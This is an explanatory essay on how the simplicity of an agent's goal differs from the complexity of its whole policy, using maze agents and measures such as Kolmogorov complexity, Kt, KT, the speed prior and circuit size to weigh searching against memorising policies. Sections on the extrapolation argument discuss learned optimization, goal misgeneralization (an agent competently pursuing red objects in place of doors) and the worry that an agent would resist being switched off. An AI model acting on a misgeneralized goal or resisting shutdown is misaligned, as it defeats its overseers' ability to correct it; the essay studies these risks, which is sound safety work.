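# Simplicity of a goal versus simplicity of the whole policy that pursues it

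## What is the difference between a simple goal and a simple agent?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. People usually describe an agent by its goal, such as winning at chess or delivering a parcel. These descriptions are short even though most of the programs are large. A strong chess program contains an enormous amount of information about which arrangements of pieces are good, and none of it appears in the phrase "win at chess". Someone who calls an agent simple may mean that its goal takes few words to state or that the entire program is small, and many agents are simple only in the first sense.

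The difference between a simple goal and a simple agent matters for a common argument about AI safety. Developers can test a system in only some of the situations it will meet. According to the argument, if the system has behaved in every test as though it pursues some short goal, it will pursue that goal in untested situations too. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how short the goal is, but the goal is only a small part of the system.

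### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent has to leave a maze. It starts with a map showing the walls, its own position and the exit, then moves one square at a time until it is out. The agent's policy is the complete rule that determines what it does given everything it observes. Here, the policy determines the next step for every map and every square on it.

The maze agent's terminal goal is what it pursues for its own sake, in this case being at the exit. It may head for a certain junction on the way, but only because the exit lies beyond it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls such intermediate aims instrumental, and describes a simple case in which a reward that mixes them even slightly with the terminal goal produces badly wrong behaviour. A maze agent that valued the junction for itself might walk there and stay.

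The goal "reach the exit" is three words long, but to act on it the agent needs a world model, which represents how things are and what actions would lead to. For example, the model represents that black lines on the map are walls, that a step north changes the position by one square, and that a step into a wall changes nothing. The agent also needs a planner, a procedure that turns the goal and the world model into actions. A simple planner searches outward from the starting square, marks every square it can reach and how it got there, and traces the route back once it finds the exit. The agent may also have heuristics, stored rules of thumb such as "keep the wall on your left" that pick an action without working out its consequences.

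Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation between these parts as p(R) = π. R is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. It is the usual way to write down a goal in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error on numerical rewards. The planner p turns R into the policy π. The world model, which the equation leaves implicit, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For the maze, R is very simple, giving 1 for stepping onto the exit and 0 for everything else. The policy, written out in full, has an entry for every square of every maze the agent might get.

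In the discussion under Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), a commenter illustrated this gap with hypothetical sizes for a chess program like AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The commenter assumed 100 bytes of machine code for the checkmate test, 50,000 bytes for the code that trains the player, and a billion bytes for the trained network. The checkmate test doesn't contain the knowledge needed to play well. Which of the three numbers counts as the agent's complexity depends on the measure.

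Some agents do not contain their goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy π(a | h; ψ), which picks an action a from the history h so far and a goal ψ supplied from outside. The user can enter "reach the exit" today and "reach the fountain, then the exit" tomorrow without changing the policy. The agent's competence is described by its failure rate relative to the best possible agent and the maximum depth of the goals for which that rate holds (roughly, how many sub-goals a goal may chain together). Two agents given the same goal can differ in competence.

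### Searching and memorising

Two agents can behave identically on all thousand mazes used in training but choose their actions in very different ways. One has a searching policy, which looks at run time for an action that achieves the goal. The other has a memorising policy, which stores the right actions for the situations that came up in training. For example, it recognises maze 412 and retrieves "north, north, east". On a maze that wasn't in training, the searching agent can still look for a route, but the memorising agent has no stored actions to use.

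Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. They insist that this depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, is not an optimizer. In their maze example, listing every turn through a long, complicated maze takes a long description, while a general procedure for finding paths through mazes is fairly short.

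We can't tell the agents apart by watching them in familiar mazes, so we have to change something. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and works through the possible continuations to find the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play the same moves under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the player that reads the rules is still optimal, but the one using the table loses to nearly anyone. Psychologists have long run a version of this test on animals. In the test that Abel and Ho describe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, that counts as evidence that it represents a goal; if it keeps going there, it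 has a habit.

Real systems can combine search with heuristics. The best chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss use learned heuristics to guide an explicit search. A maze agent could likewise plan ten steps ahead and use a rule of thumb for the rest. Search is also an imperfect sign of goal pursuit. Shah's counterexample is an agent that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A, and Shah adds that many humans pursue goals even though their brains store no goal for them to consult.

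### Where the idea of compact goals comes from

The usual source for the idea that goals are compact is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an agent, typically a human expert, and infers a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Ng and Russell justify this approach by calling the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task, in a sentence that Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

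That sentence compares a reward function with a policy, and "succinct" describes the definition of a task. An agent that performs the task need not be small. Someone who has the reward function still has to find a good policy for it, which takes either a world model and a planner or a lot of trial and error.

The claim that a reward function is more succinct than a policy is plausible for mazes. Campolo's example is a reward function that gives every square the same small penalty except the exit. This rule depends only on whether a square is the exit, so it works unchanged in a larger maze, whereas a table of moves needs another entry for each new square. But Campolo also points out that one can construct a reward function for any policy, and if the rewards follow no pattern, the list of them is as long as the table. Armstrong and Mindermann are accordingly more careful than Ng and Russell,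 saying that the reward function is "usually" much more succinct than the policy, especially in tasks that call for planning.

Another reason to write tasks down as goals is that goals combine better than behaviours do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one best route to a big cheese via a small blue one, and another via a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk between the small cheeses and miss both. If it combined the goals before planning a route, it would collect all three cheeses.

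Reward functions cannot express every task. Abel and Ho report a theorem from 2021 that in every finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no ordinary reward function can express. For example, suppose every route passes through two gates, each with a left and a right door, and both doors of the first gate open onto the same passage. A route is acceptable if it uses the same side twice. That description is short, but no reward function that depends only on the current square and step can express the task. Under any such function, left-left and right-right together earn exactly as much as left-right and right-left together, so the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

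The claim that rewards are "transferable" also needs qualifying. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that a reward can in principle carry over to an environment that works differently, while a copied policy stays tied to the old one. But the right reward is hard to find. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, always including the one that is zero everywhere, since it makes no action worse than any other. They addressed this partly by preferring reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states, so they used succinctness to choose among the candidates as well as valuing it in the result. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a recovered reward does carry over. Demonstrations in two sufficiently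 different environments can be enough for the reward to transfer to any new one, but the guarantee for a single expert covers only small changes to the environment.

### The extrapolation argument

Suppose the maze agent has found its way out of all thousand training mazes. An observer sums this up as "it is trying to reach the exit" and predicts that it will reach the exit of a new maze. For Shah, the purpose of attributing goals is to make predictions like this. The standard worry about off switches relies on the same kind of prediction. An agent that fetches coffee cannot do so once it is off, so one expects it to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even though nobody tried during training.

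The argument from a short goal to behaviour in untested situations, the extrapolation argument, needs three separate claims.

(a) Training yields a goal-pursuing policy and not a bundle of stored responses.

(b) The goal that the policy pursues is the one we have in mind and not another that fits the same training.

(c) The policy's knowledge and planning still work in the new situation.

The memorising agent shows how (a) can be false. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour, from the objective its internal search uses. Arguably everything has an objective of the first kind, even a brick, because one can always say that a thing's aim is to do whatever it does. "Reach the exit" is a far better summary than that, and it fits the memorising agent perfectly on all thousand mazes, but it only summarises the agent's behaviour.

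Claim (b) can fail even for an agent that really does search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine mazes in which the agent earns its reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit the training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" of reward functions consistent with training and assumes, as a simplification, that training draws one of them uniformly at random. This assumption gives a short goal no advantage over a long one, so anyone who argues from simplicity to (b) has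 to reject it.

As for (c), suppose the new maps mark walls with dotted lines. The agent still searches for the exit, but its world model is now wrong, so it walks into walls. Or suppose the maze is a thousand times larger and the planner runs out of time. Both agents fail through incompetence, which is usually less dangerous than competently pursuing a goal nobody wanted, as the agent that heads for red objects does.

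None of the three claims is about whether the goal is good. "Keep everyone else from the exit" is about as short as "reach the exit" and requires the same map reading and much the same route finding. If the argument shows that a helpful goal will survive the move to new situations, it shows the same for a harmful one. People use it both to predict that a dangerous system will stay dangerous and to hope that a well-behaved one will stay well-behaved. Better evidence for (a) and (c) should encourage the hopeful only to the extent that they are also sure of (b).

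The shortness of a goal seems to support (a) most clearly, but the length of "reach the exit" leaves out the route-finder and the map reader, which also count towards the agent's complexity. Without counting them, a training process that favours simple solutions ought to arrive at search, since one goal and one route-finder account for a thousand routes, while the memorising policy needs a thousand entries. Shortness seems to give (b) some support. If no training maze had more than 400 squares, then "reach the exit, but sit down in any maze of more than 400 squares" fits the training as well as the plain goal does, and it is longer. But shortness doesn't help to decide between a goal about doors and a goal about red things. It seems to give (c) no support, since the length of "reach the exit" has no bearing on whether the agent can read a dotted line. A defender could answer that one general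 route-finder for all mazes is itself simple and likely to work in the next maze. That may be so, but this is the simplicity of the planner, not of the goal.

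## How do description length, running time and circuit size rank the same agents?

An agent's goal, world model and planner all take up space, so comparing whole agents requires measuring these parts in a single unit. Computer scientists use several such units, which differ mainly in how heavily they count running time. Some ignore it, even if a program runs for a billion years, while others count each step of computation as much as a bit of program. An agent that stores little and computes a lot therefore looks simple when running time is ignored and complicated when it is counted.

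### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced the idea independently in the mid-1960s. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

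The K of a policy is the length of the shortest program that outputs a table of what the agent does for everything it could observe. The program need not resemble the agent's own code, and it can take any amount of time to run.

The hypothetical chess program has 50,000 bytes of training code and a billion-byte network. The training code generates its own games, so it needs no outside data. If its random choices come from a fixed seed, running it again produces exactly the same network. The training code plus an instruction to play with the resulting network is therefore a complete program for the policy, so K is at most a little over 50,000 bytes (about 400,000 bits), however large the network is. This program would have to retrain the network before making its first move, but running time does not affect K.

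K depends on the programming language, but its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant number of bits. Suppose a string has a short program in Python. A LISP programmer can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put the Python program after it. The LISP version is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. Bédard calls this result the invariance theorem and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

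The choice of description language matters a great deal for short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given string there is a machine on which that string has the lowest possible complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about agents, imagining a language in which the single character "0" encodes both a favoured planner and its reward function. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that estimates from sensible languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is still large compared with a goal that takes only a dozen bits to describe.

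*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the choice of a natural programming language as an open question. When predicting a computable sequence, a predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs makes at most a constant number of extra mistakes after a change of language. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by weighing all computable environments in a similar way, has no such guarantee, and a bad language can change its behaviour drastically. One could require a language that is easy to translate into some reference language, but one would then have to choose the reference language.

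No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a billion. Writing "a billion" takes only about 30 bits, so the second program would be hardly longer than the first. If it were shorter than a billion bits, it would have printed a string that no program of that length can print. Otherwise, a large enough threshold would produce the same contradiction.

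One can still prove that K is small by exhibiting a short program. But Chaitin showed that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is some number of bits that no particular string's K can be proved to exceed. In Bédard's example, the axioms have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings have a K above 5,000, but the axioms don't prove this for any of them. A figure for the description length of a realistic policy is normally the length of the shortest program anyone has thought of.

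### Charging for time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and takes the smallest total over all programs that produce the object:

Kt(x) = min over programs p of ( |p| + log₂ t ),

where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is the number of steps it takes to produce x. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. This is a very low price. A search of 10^120 steps, far beyond any physical computer, adds 399 bits.

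The logarithm of running time in Kt comes from a way of searching for programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) instructions, where |p| is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit longer gets half the time, but there are twice as many programs of that length, so every length gets an equal share of the work. A program finishes within phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Kt is therefore the number of the phase in which the search first produces the object, up to rounding.

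KT, with a capital T, adds the running time itself:

KT(x) = min over programs p of ( |p| + t ).

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) study KT in *Power from Random Strings* because it is closely linked to circuit size. If training the chess network took 10^24 steps, retraining it for every move adds about 80 bits under Kt, so the training code still scores lowest of the policy descriptions considered here. Under KT, retraining adds 10^24, so storing all eight billion bits of the trained network and running it scores far lower.

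These definitions differ in which running time they count, and the difference matters for policies. Levin's original version counts the time to print the whole object. A maze 64 cells wide and 64 high has 4,096 cells, so if each can be open or blocked, there are 2^4,096 possible maps. Printing a policy table for all of them takes more than 2^4,096 steps, and even the logarithm of that is over 4,000. Allender and colleagues instead have the program compute one entry of the table at a time and count only the time for that entry, which for an agent is the time it needs to respond to a single map. The maze comparison below uses their version.

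Measures that include running time also depend more on the choice of machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to K. It can add a logarithmic term to Kt, because one machine may take somewhat longer than another to do the same work, and it can multiply KT by a logarithmic factor. The least stable measure is the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed time limit. Allender and colleagues warn that changing the machine can then make a huge difference, since a program that barely meets the limit on one machine may miss it on another.

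In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed assigning probabilities to objects before seeing any evidence, with low probabilities for those that take long to compute. The total probability of all objects that a computer cannot produce within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, defines the speed prior of a string as the probability that a computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses determine its program and running time. The computer starts with no program and an allowance of one instruction. Whenever it exceeds the allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. Whenever it needs another bit of program, a toss supplies the bit and the allowance halves.

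Each bit of program therefore needs two lucky tosses, one to get the right bit and one to make up for the halved time allowance. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program of length |p| that takes t steps contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t to the probability of its output. This is a penalty of 2|p| + log₂ t bits. The speed prior thus counts length twice, so it gives time less weight relative to length than Kt does. They also define a variant in which each program contributes 2^(−|p|)/t, which exactly matches the penalty in Kt.

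Kt, KT and the speed prior are all speed measures, which penalize computation time as well as program length. However, they can penalize the same computation by very different amounts. Increasing a program's running time from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds one bit under Kt and 1,000 bits under KT.

### Circuit size

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which computes a new bit from one or two others. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it for inputs of a given size. Allender notes in *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* that one could equally count wires, or the bits needed to write the circuit down. Allender and colleagues count connections instead of gates, which makes little difference when each gate has at most two inputs.

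Circuits differ from programs in two ways that matter for agents. A program can reuse the same instructions in a loop, but a circuit has no loops and needs new gates for every repetition. A program can also skip whatever the current input doesn't require. If it stores a million routes, it can read only the one it needs, whereas a circuit must contain the gates for all million, and they all count toward its size. Circuit size therefore combines length and running time, which are fairly separate measures for a program.

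A policy with a small circuit always has a fairly short description. A circuit of s gates can be written as a list that gives each gate's type and the numbers of the one or two gates or inputs that feed it. Each number takes about log₂ s bits, provided there aren't many more inputs than gates, so the whole list takes roughly s log s bits. The course notes *Lecture 3*, on hard functions, give 10 s log s as a safe upper limit. A short program can read the list and evaluate the gates in order, so the policy's K is at most about the length of the list.

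A short program may need an enormous circuit, so the reverse does not hold. The proof is by counting. There are 2^(2^n) functions that turn n bits into one bit, but at most 2^(10 s log s) circuits of size s. For s = 2^n/100n there are far fewer circuits than functions, so most functions have no circuit that small. Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions need about 2^n/n gates, and Lupanov proved in 1965 that no function needs much more (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004).

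A program can list all functions of 100 bits in a fixed order, compare each with every circuit of up to 2^100/10,000 gates, and stop at the first function that none of them computes. It then uses that function to answer whatever question it receives. The program takes perhaps a page to write, so the function has a small K, but its smallest circuit has more than 10^26 gates. K also does not include the program's running time, which is extremely long.

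KT is much closer to circuit size. Allender and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, circuit size is at most about the fourth power of KT, and KT is at most about the square of circuit size. Complexity theorists consider this close because it rules out exponential gaps, but the bounds are loose enough that the two measures could still rank a particular pair of agents differently.

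K and Kt also correspond to circuit size, for circuits that may include unusually powerful gates. K roughly tracks the size of the smallest circuit with gates that can determine in one step whether a given program ever stops, which no computer can do in general. Kt roughly tracks the size of the smallest circuit with gates that can solve in one step any problem an ordinary computer could solve in exponential time. Low K or low Kt is therefore weak evidence that an agent could run on ordinary hardware.

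### An upper bound on the length of a policy

The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. It can be much smaller than K(x). For example, "cell 2,741" completely describes a place to an agent whose world model contains numbered cells. Without the world model, the description would also have to include what a cell is and how the numbering works.

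This gives a precise way to add up the parts of an agent. Let W be its world model, P its planner, G its goal and π its policy. Then

K(π) ≤ K(W) + K(P | W) + K(G | W, P) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the agent.

To see why, we can build a program for the policy π out of three shorter ones. The first is the shortest program that outputs the world model W, the second is the shortest that outputs the planner P given W, and the third is the shortest that outputs the goal G given both. A fixed set of instructions at the start runs the three in turn, stores their results, applies P to G and W, and outputs the resulting policy. These instructions are the same for every agent, so their length is included in c. The whole program outputs π, so the shortest program for π cannot be longer.

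Bédard handles the technicality of separating one program from the next by using a version of K in which every program must mark its own end, as programs in real languages do. The plain version also requires recording the programs' lengths, which adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The formula is only an upper bound, because a shorter program without a goal may produce the same behaviour. Consider an agent with an excellent map reader and an excellent planner whose goal is to stay where it is. The right-hand side runs to thousands of bits, but the policy is "never move", which takes a dozen or so. Any knowledge that never affects the agent's actions also widens this gap, since it adds to K(W) without changing the policy.

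Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner and reward function that produce a given policy cannot together be much shorter to describe than the policy, because applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation. A policy that is hard to describe must therefore come from a complicated planner, a complicated reward function or both, where the planner includes the world model.

A short goal doesn't limit the length of the policy. It makes K(G | W, P) small, but the other two terms can be arbitrarily large. A doctor and a quack may both have the goal of curing the patient, but only the doctor's policy contains a medical education. The goal doesn't set a minimum length either, since the agent that never moves has a short policy whatever its goal is.

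When a measure includes running time, the description lengths of the planner and the goal still add up, but the running time can't be divided between them because it depends on the combination. Armstrong and Mindermann write the Kt of a planner and a reward function as the sum of their lengths plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. "Checkmate the opponent" is quick to check on a given board but very slow to plan for, so you can't tell from the length of the goal how complex pursuing it will be under Kt or KT.

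### The maze in numbers

The searching and memorising agents are a good test case because they behave identically on all the training mazes. The figures below are invented, but their proportions are reasonable.

Suppose each maze is 64 cells wide and 64 high, for a total of 4,096 cells. In this version the exit is always in the same cell and the map doesn't mark it, so the goal has to specify the cell, which takes 12 bits because 4,096 is 2^12. If the map-reading program takes 2,500 bits and the planner 1,500, the route-finder takes 4,000 bits. Leaving out the constant, the bound for the searching policy is then 4,000 + 12 = 4,012 bits, of which the goal accounts for 0.3 per cent.

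The memorising policy stores a route for each maze. A move in one of four directions takes two bits, so a route of 200 moves takes 400 bits, and k routes take 400 × k bits.

A route-finder that spreads outward from the start can keep a list of the cells it has just reached and look only at their neighbours. It then handles each cell about once, so its running time is about 4,096 steps if each cell takes one step. Reading out a stored route takes 400 steps, one for each bit. The base-2 logarithms of these running times are about 12 and 9.

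A circuit's gates are fixed before it receives the map, so it cannot use a list to choose which cell to process next. Because any cell might be needed next, the simplest solution is to update all 4,096 cells at every step, with separate gates for each step. In the worst maze, the route winds through almost every cell, so the circuit needs about 4,096 steps. At one gate per update, it needs 4,096 × 4,096 gates, or nearly 17 million. The memorising circuit needs one gate for each stored bit.

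| Measure | Cost of searching | Cost of memorising k mazes | Searching is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (length) | 4,012 | 400 × k | 11 mazes |
| Kt (length plus log of time) | 4,012 + 12 = 4,024 | 400 × k + 9 | 11 mazes |
| KT (length plus time) | 4,012 + 4,096 = 8,108 | 400 × k + 400 | 20 mazes |
| Circuit size (gates) | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 400 × k | about 42,000 mazes |

The speed prior doubles the lengths, so searching scores 8,036 and memorising k mazes scores 800 × k + 9. Searching therefore again becomes the simpler policy at 11 mazes. Counting the logarithm of time makes almost no difference here because the search is short. Counting time in full nearly doubles the number of mazes needed, and counting gates multiplies it by nearly four thousand.

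The number of mazes at which the ranking changes is much less sensitive to assumptions under K than under circuit size. If switching programming languages added 300 bits to the searching policy, the ranking under K would still change at 11 mazes, although 300 bits is 25 times the length of the goal. An extra 20,000 bits, which Kolmogorov thought unreasonable, would move the change to 61 mazes. Under circuit size, the ranking changes at about 210,000 mazes if a realistic update takes five gates rather than one. It changes at just over 2,000 if the circuit only has to handle routes of up to 200 moves, because it then needs 200 steps rather than 4,096. That circuit would fail on any maze with a longer route, so it is a worse searcher, but it might do perfectly well in training.

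The table also leaves out what the memorising policy needs to recognise a maze. The policy has to match each maze to its route, and the stored routes don't contain the information to do that. If it stored a complete map of each maze at one bit per cell, the first map would take 4,096 bits, and searching would have the shorter description under K from the first maze. It could instead store a short code calculated from each map. With 30 bits per code, searching becomes shorter under K at 10 mazes instead of 11. Recognition can only add to what memorising requires, so including it lowers every threshold.

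The table also simplifies the comparison because its figures are for particular programs and circuits, and there may be shorter, faster or smaller ones. The routes follow from the maps, so the route-finder compresses them. The shortest program for the memorising policy might therefore contain a route-finder, with an instruction to use it only on the training mazes and to stand still everywhere else. There are also mixed policies, such as one that stores the awkward stretches of a maze and searches the rest. For a real training process, one would have to compare all of these, and the best-ranked policy might be neither of the two in the table.

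Larger mazes widen the gap between the measures. Searching saves more description length over storing routes, but this kind of search also needs more gates. If the width and height double and routes become twice as long, the route-finder stays the same, the goal grows to 14 bits, and each stored route takes 800 bits. The searching agent then has the lower K from 6 mazes upward, instead of 11. But its circuit must update 16,384 cells at each of 16,384 steps, so it is smaller than the circuit that stores routes only from about 336,000 mazes upward.

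With the original mazes, the measures disagree at any number of training mazes between 11 and about 42,000. Up to 19, searching is simpler under K and Kt, while memorising is simpler under KT and circuit size. From 20 on, memorising is simpler only under circuit size. In the earlier example of a thousand mazes, searching takes 4,012 bits under K and memorising takes 400,000, but searching needs nearly 17 million gates and memorising needs 400,000. Choosing the shortest program therefore gives an agent that can find its way out of maze 1,001, which the agent with the smallest circuit has no route for.

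## Do the shortest, fastest or smallest programs pursue goals?

Search supports claim (a) of the extrapolation argument, that training yields a goal-pursuing policy, only if it beats every other policy that fits the training mazes equally well, not just a table of routes.

### Search as compression

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger gave two reasons to expect trained systems to use search: it works well in new situations, and it is a relatively simple procedure. He added that heuristics can produce the same behaviour in training, so the outcome depends on which of the equally successful systems training tends to produce.

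Hubinger and colleagues explain that search is useful because it compresses a policy. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple policies. A policy that searches can be simple and still produce complicated behaviour, because it contains a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. It can also leave out any facts about its surroundings that it can work out at run time.

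The saving is largest when the details of a task vary a lot but one strategy suits them all. Chess has an enormous number of positions, and looking ahead with heuristics works in every one. If someone labels images of random noise at random, there is no pattern to exploit, so no program that reproduces the labels is much shorter than the list of labels itself.

In the invented figures for the maze agent, the searching policy takes 4,012 bits and each move of a stored route takes two. Even with only one training maze, the searching policy is therefore shorter than the stored route if the route has more than 2,006 moves.

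This argument shows that a short searching program exists, but not that the shortest program searches. Suppose no training maze contains a loop, and agents don't have to get out quickly. An agent that keeps the wall on its left will then eventually pass through every cell, including the exit. This rule needs no planner, and if the run ends when the agent reaches the exit, the rule doesn't need to mention the exit either. It is probably far shorter than the route-finder, and it succeeds in every training maze, but an agent following it can circle forever in a maze with loops.

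A commenter under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects more generally that a preference for short programs applies to the length of the whole program, not the length of its goal, and that most short programs with a given behaviour don't cleanly pursue a goal. Training only requires a program to behave well, so the program need not be ready to pursue any goal consistently.

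Even if the shortest program pursues a goal cleanly, training may still produce one that doesn't. Suppose a training process picks programs at random and halves a program's chances for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than the shortest is then 1,024 times less likely to be picked. But if 1,024 untidy variants of that length also fit the training data, the process is as likely to pick one of them as it is to pick the shortest program. The number of such variants depends on the task and the programming language.

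### Tasks with simple rules and complicated solutions

Some theorems do show that the rules of a task can be much simpler than good play. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) prove that for a broad class of tasks, small circuits of fixed depth can compute how the environment responds and what rewards it gives, but any fixed-depth circuit for the optimal Q-function is exponentially large. The optimal Q-function gives the total reward to expect from each action if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, and a circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. They also found that in simulated robot environments, approximations of the environment's behaviour and rewards were consistently more accurate than those of the Q-function.

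*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a larger gap for tasks based on logic puzzles. Small fixed-depth circuits again describe the environment, but representing the optimal policy is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

These results support the compression argument when simplicity means description length, since a short program can contain the rules of the environment and an instruction to try every plan. The results don't show that search gives a small circuit, because the lower bounds apply to every circuit that computes the same function, including one that searches. On such tasks, a searching policy has a short description but needs either a lot of time or an enormous circuit.

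### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues base another argument for search on the variety of situations a policy has to handle. They measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits. Each bit halves the options still under consideration, so ten bits narrow 1,024 options to one.

Suppose an environment has N different situations, and each requires a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of P bits of work, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can use f(x) of these bits to build a policy that does x bits of search itself in whatever situation it meets. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the policy for particular situations. Since the situations have nothing in common, each one receives only 1/N of the tuning. The policy can, however, apply all x bits of run-time search to the situation it is in.

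The model assumes that training settles on the amount of search that gives each situation the most work in total:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], where f(x) cannot exceed P.

Here "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search takes more to build than the last.

| Number of situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
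|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 bits | 997.5 bits | 1,002.5 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 100 | 50 bits | 75 bits | 125 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits | 10 bits |

Search contributes almost nothing to performance with 10 situations, but accounts for all of it with 1,000. If N is the number of situations, one more bit of search is worth building whenever it takes fewer than N bits of training, because N bits of tuning would improve performance in each situation by only one bit.

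The result changes if a partly built search procedure is useless. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss whether training by small improvements can reach a searching policy. Suppose that building any search takes 5,000 bits before the first benefit appears, so f(x) = 5,000 + x² for any x above zero. The best policy then contains no search for up to 141 situations, but from 142 on, training puts practically everything into search.

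Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The assumption that the situations have nothing in common heavily favours search. A rule like "keep the wall on your left" helps in many mazes, so it doesn't have to be learned separately for each one. They also assume that the work needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on the number of situations, reasoning that search is a general method that looks much the same everywhere. They point out that developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the work in training and storing the results as heuristics.

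The model gives a reason to expect search in varied environments, but it doesn't include the length of the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly expects planning at run time to become very likely as AI systems grow more capable, and describes systems that can plan towards a variety of goals.

### Charging for time

Search saves storage by doing more computation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours searching policies and that penalising running time disfavours them. A time penalty favours working out useful heuristics during training, so that the policy doesn't have to derive them each time it acts. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be one that searches, though they call this speculative.

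How strongly a time penalty disfavours search depends on how the penalty grows with running time. Suppose each task has a 20-bit answer that a program can check easily but can find only by trying all 2^20 (about a million) possibilities. *Exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) points out that if the penalty is program length plus the logarithm of running time, trying them all adds 20 bits, the same as storing the answer, so search has no advantage over storage.

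That holds for one task, but a policy usually faces many. Each stored answer adds 20 bits. If the time penalty is logarithmic and applies to a single response, search adds 20 bits however many tasks there are, plus the length of the program that checks answers, say 500 bits. Ignoring the small penalty for looking up an answer, search has the lower total from 27 tasks onward. If every step counts in full, the total for search is more than a million, and it is the lower total only after about 52,000 tasks. If only time matters, stored answers do better at any realistic number of tasks. The hypothesis is therefore right about the direction in this example, but a logarithmic time penalty barely discourages search.

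*Exorcizing the speed prior* also assumes that each halving of a search's running time requires one more bit of built-in knowledge. A commenter's counterexample is solving a system of linear equations with n yes-or-no unknowns. Trial and error can take 2^n attempts, but Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school, takes a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Its program has the same length for every n, so a little built-in knowledge can save an enormous amount of time.

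*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* considers a third case, in which every policy gets the same fixed amount of computation. Replacing stored actions with a search still saves space, but the search uses computation that could have run a better policy. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics may have no shortcut to exploit.

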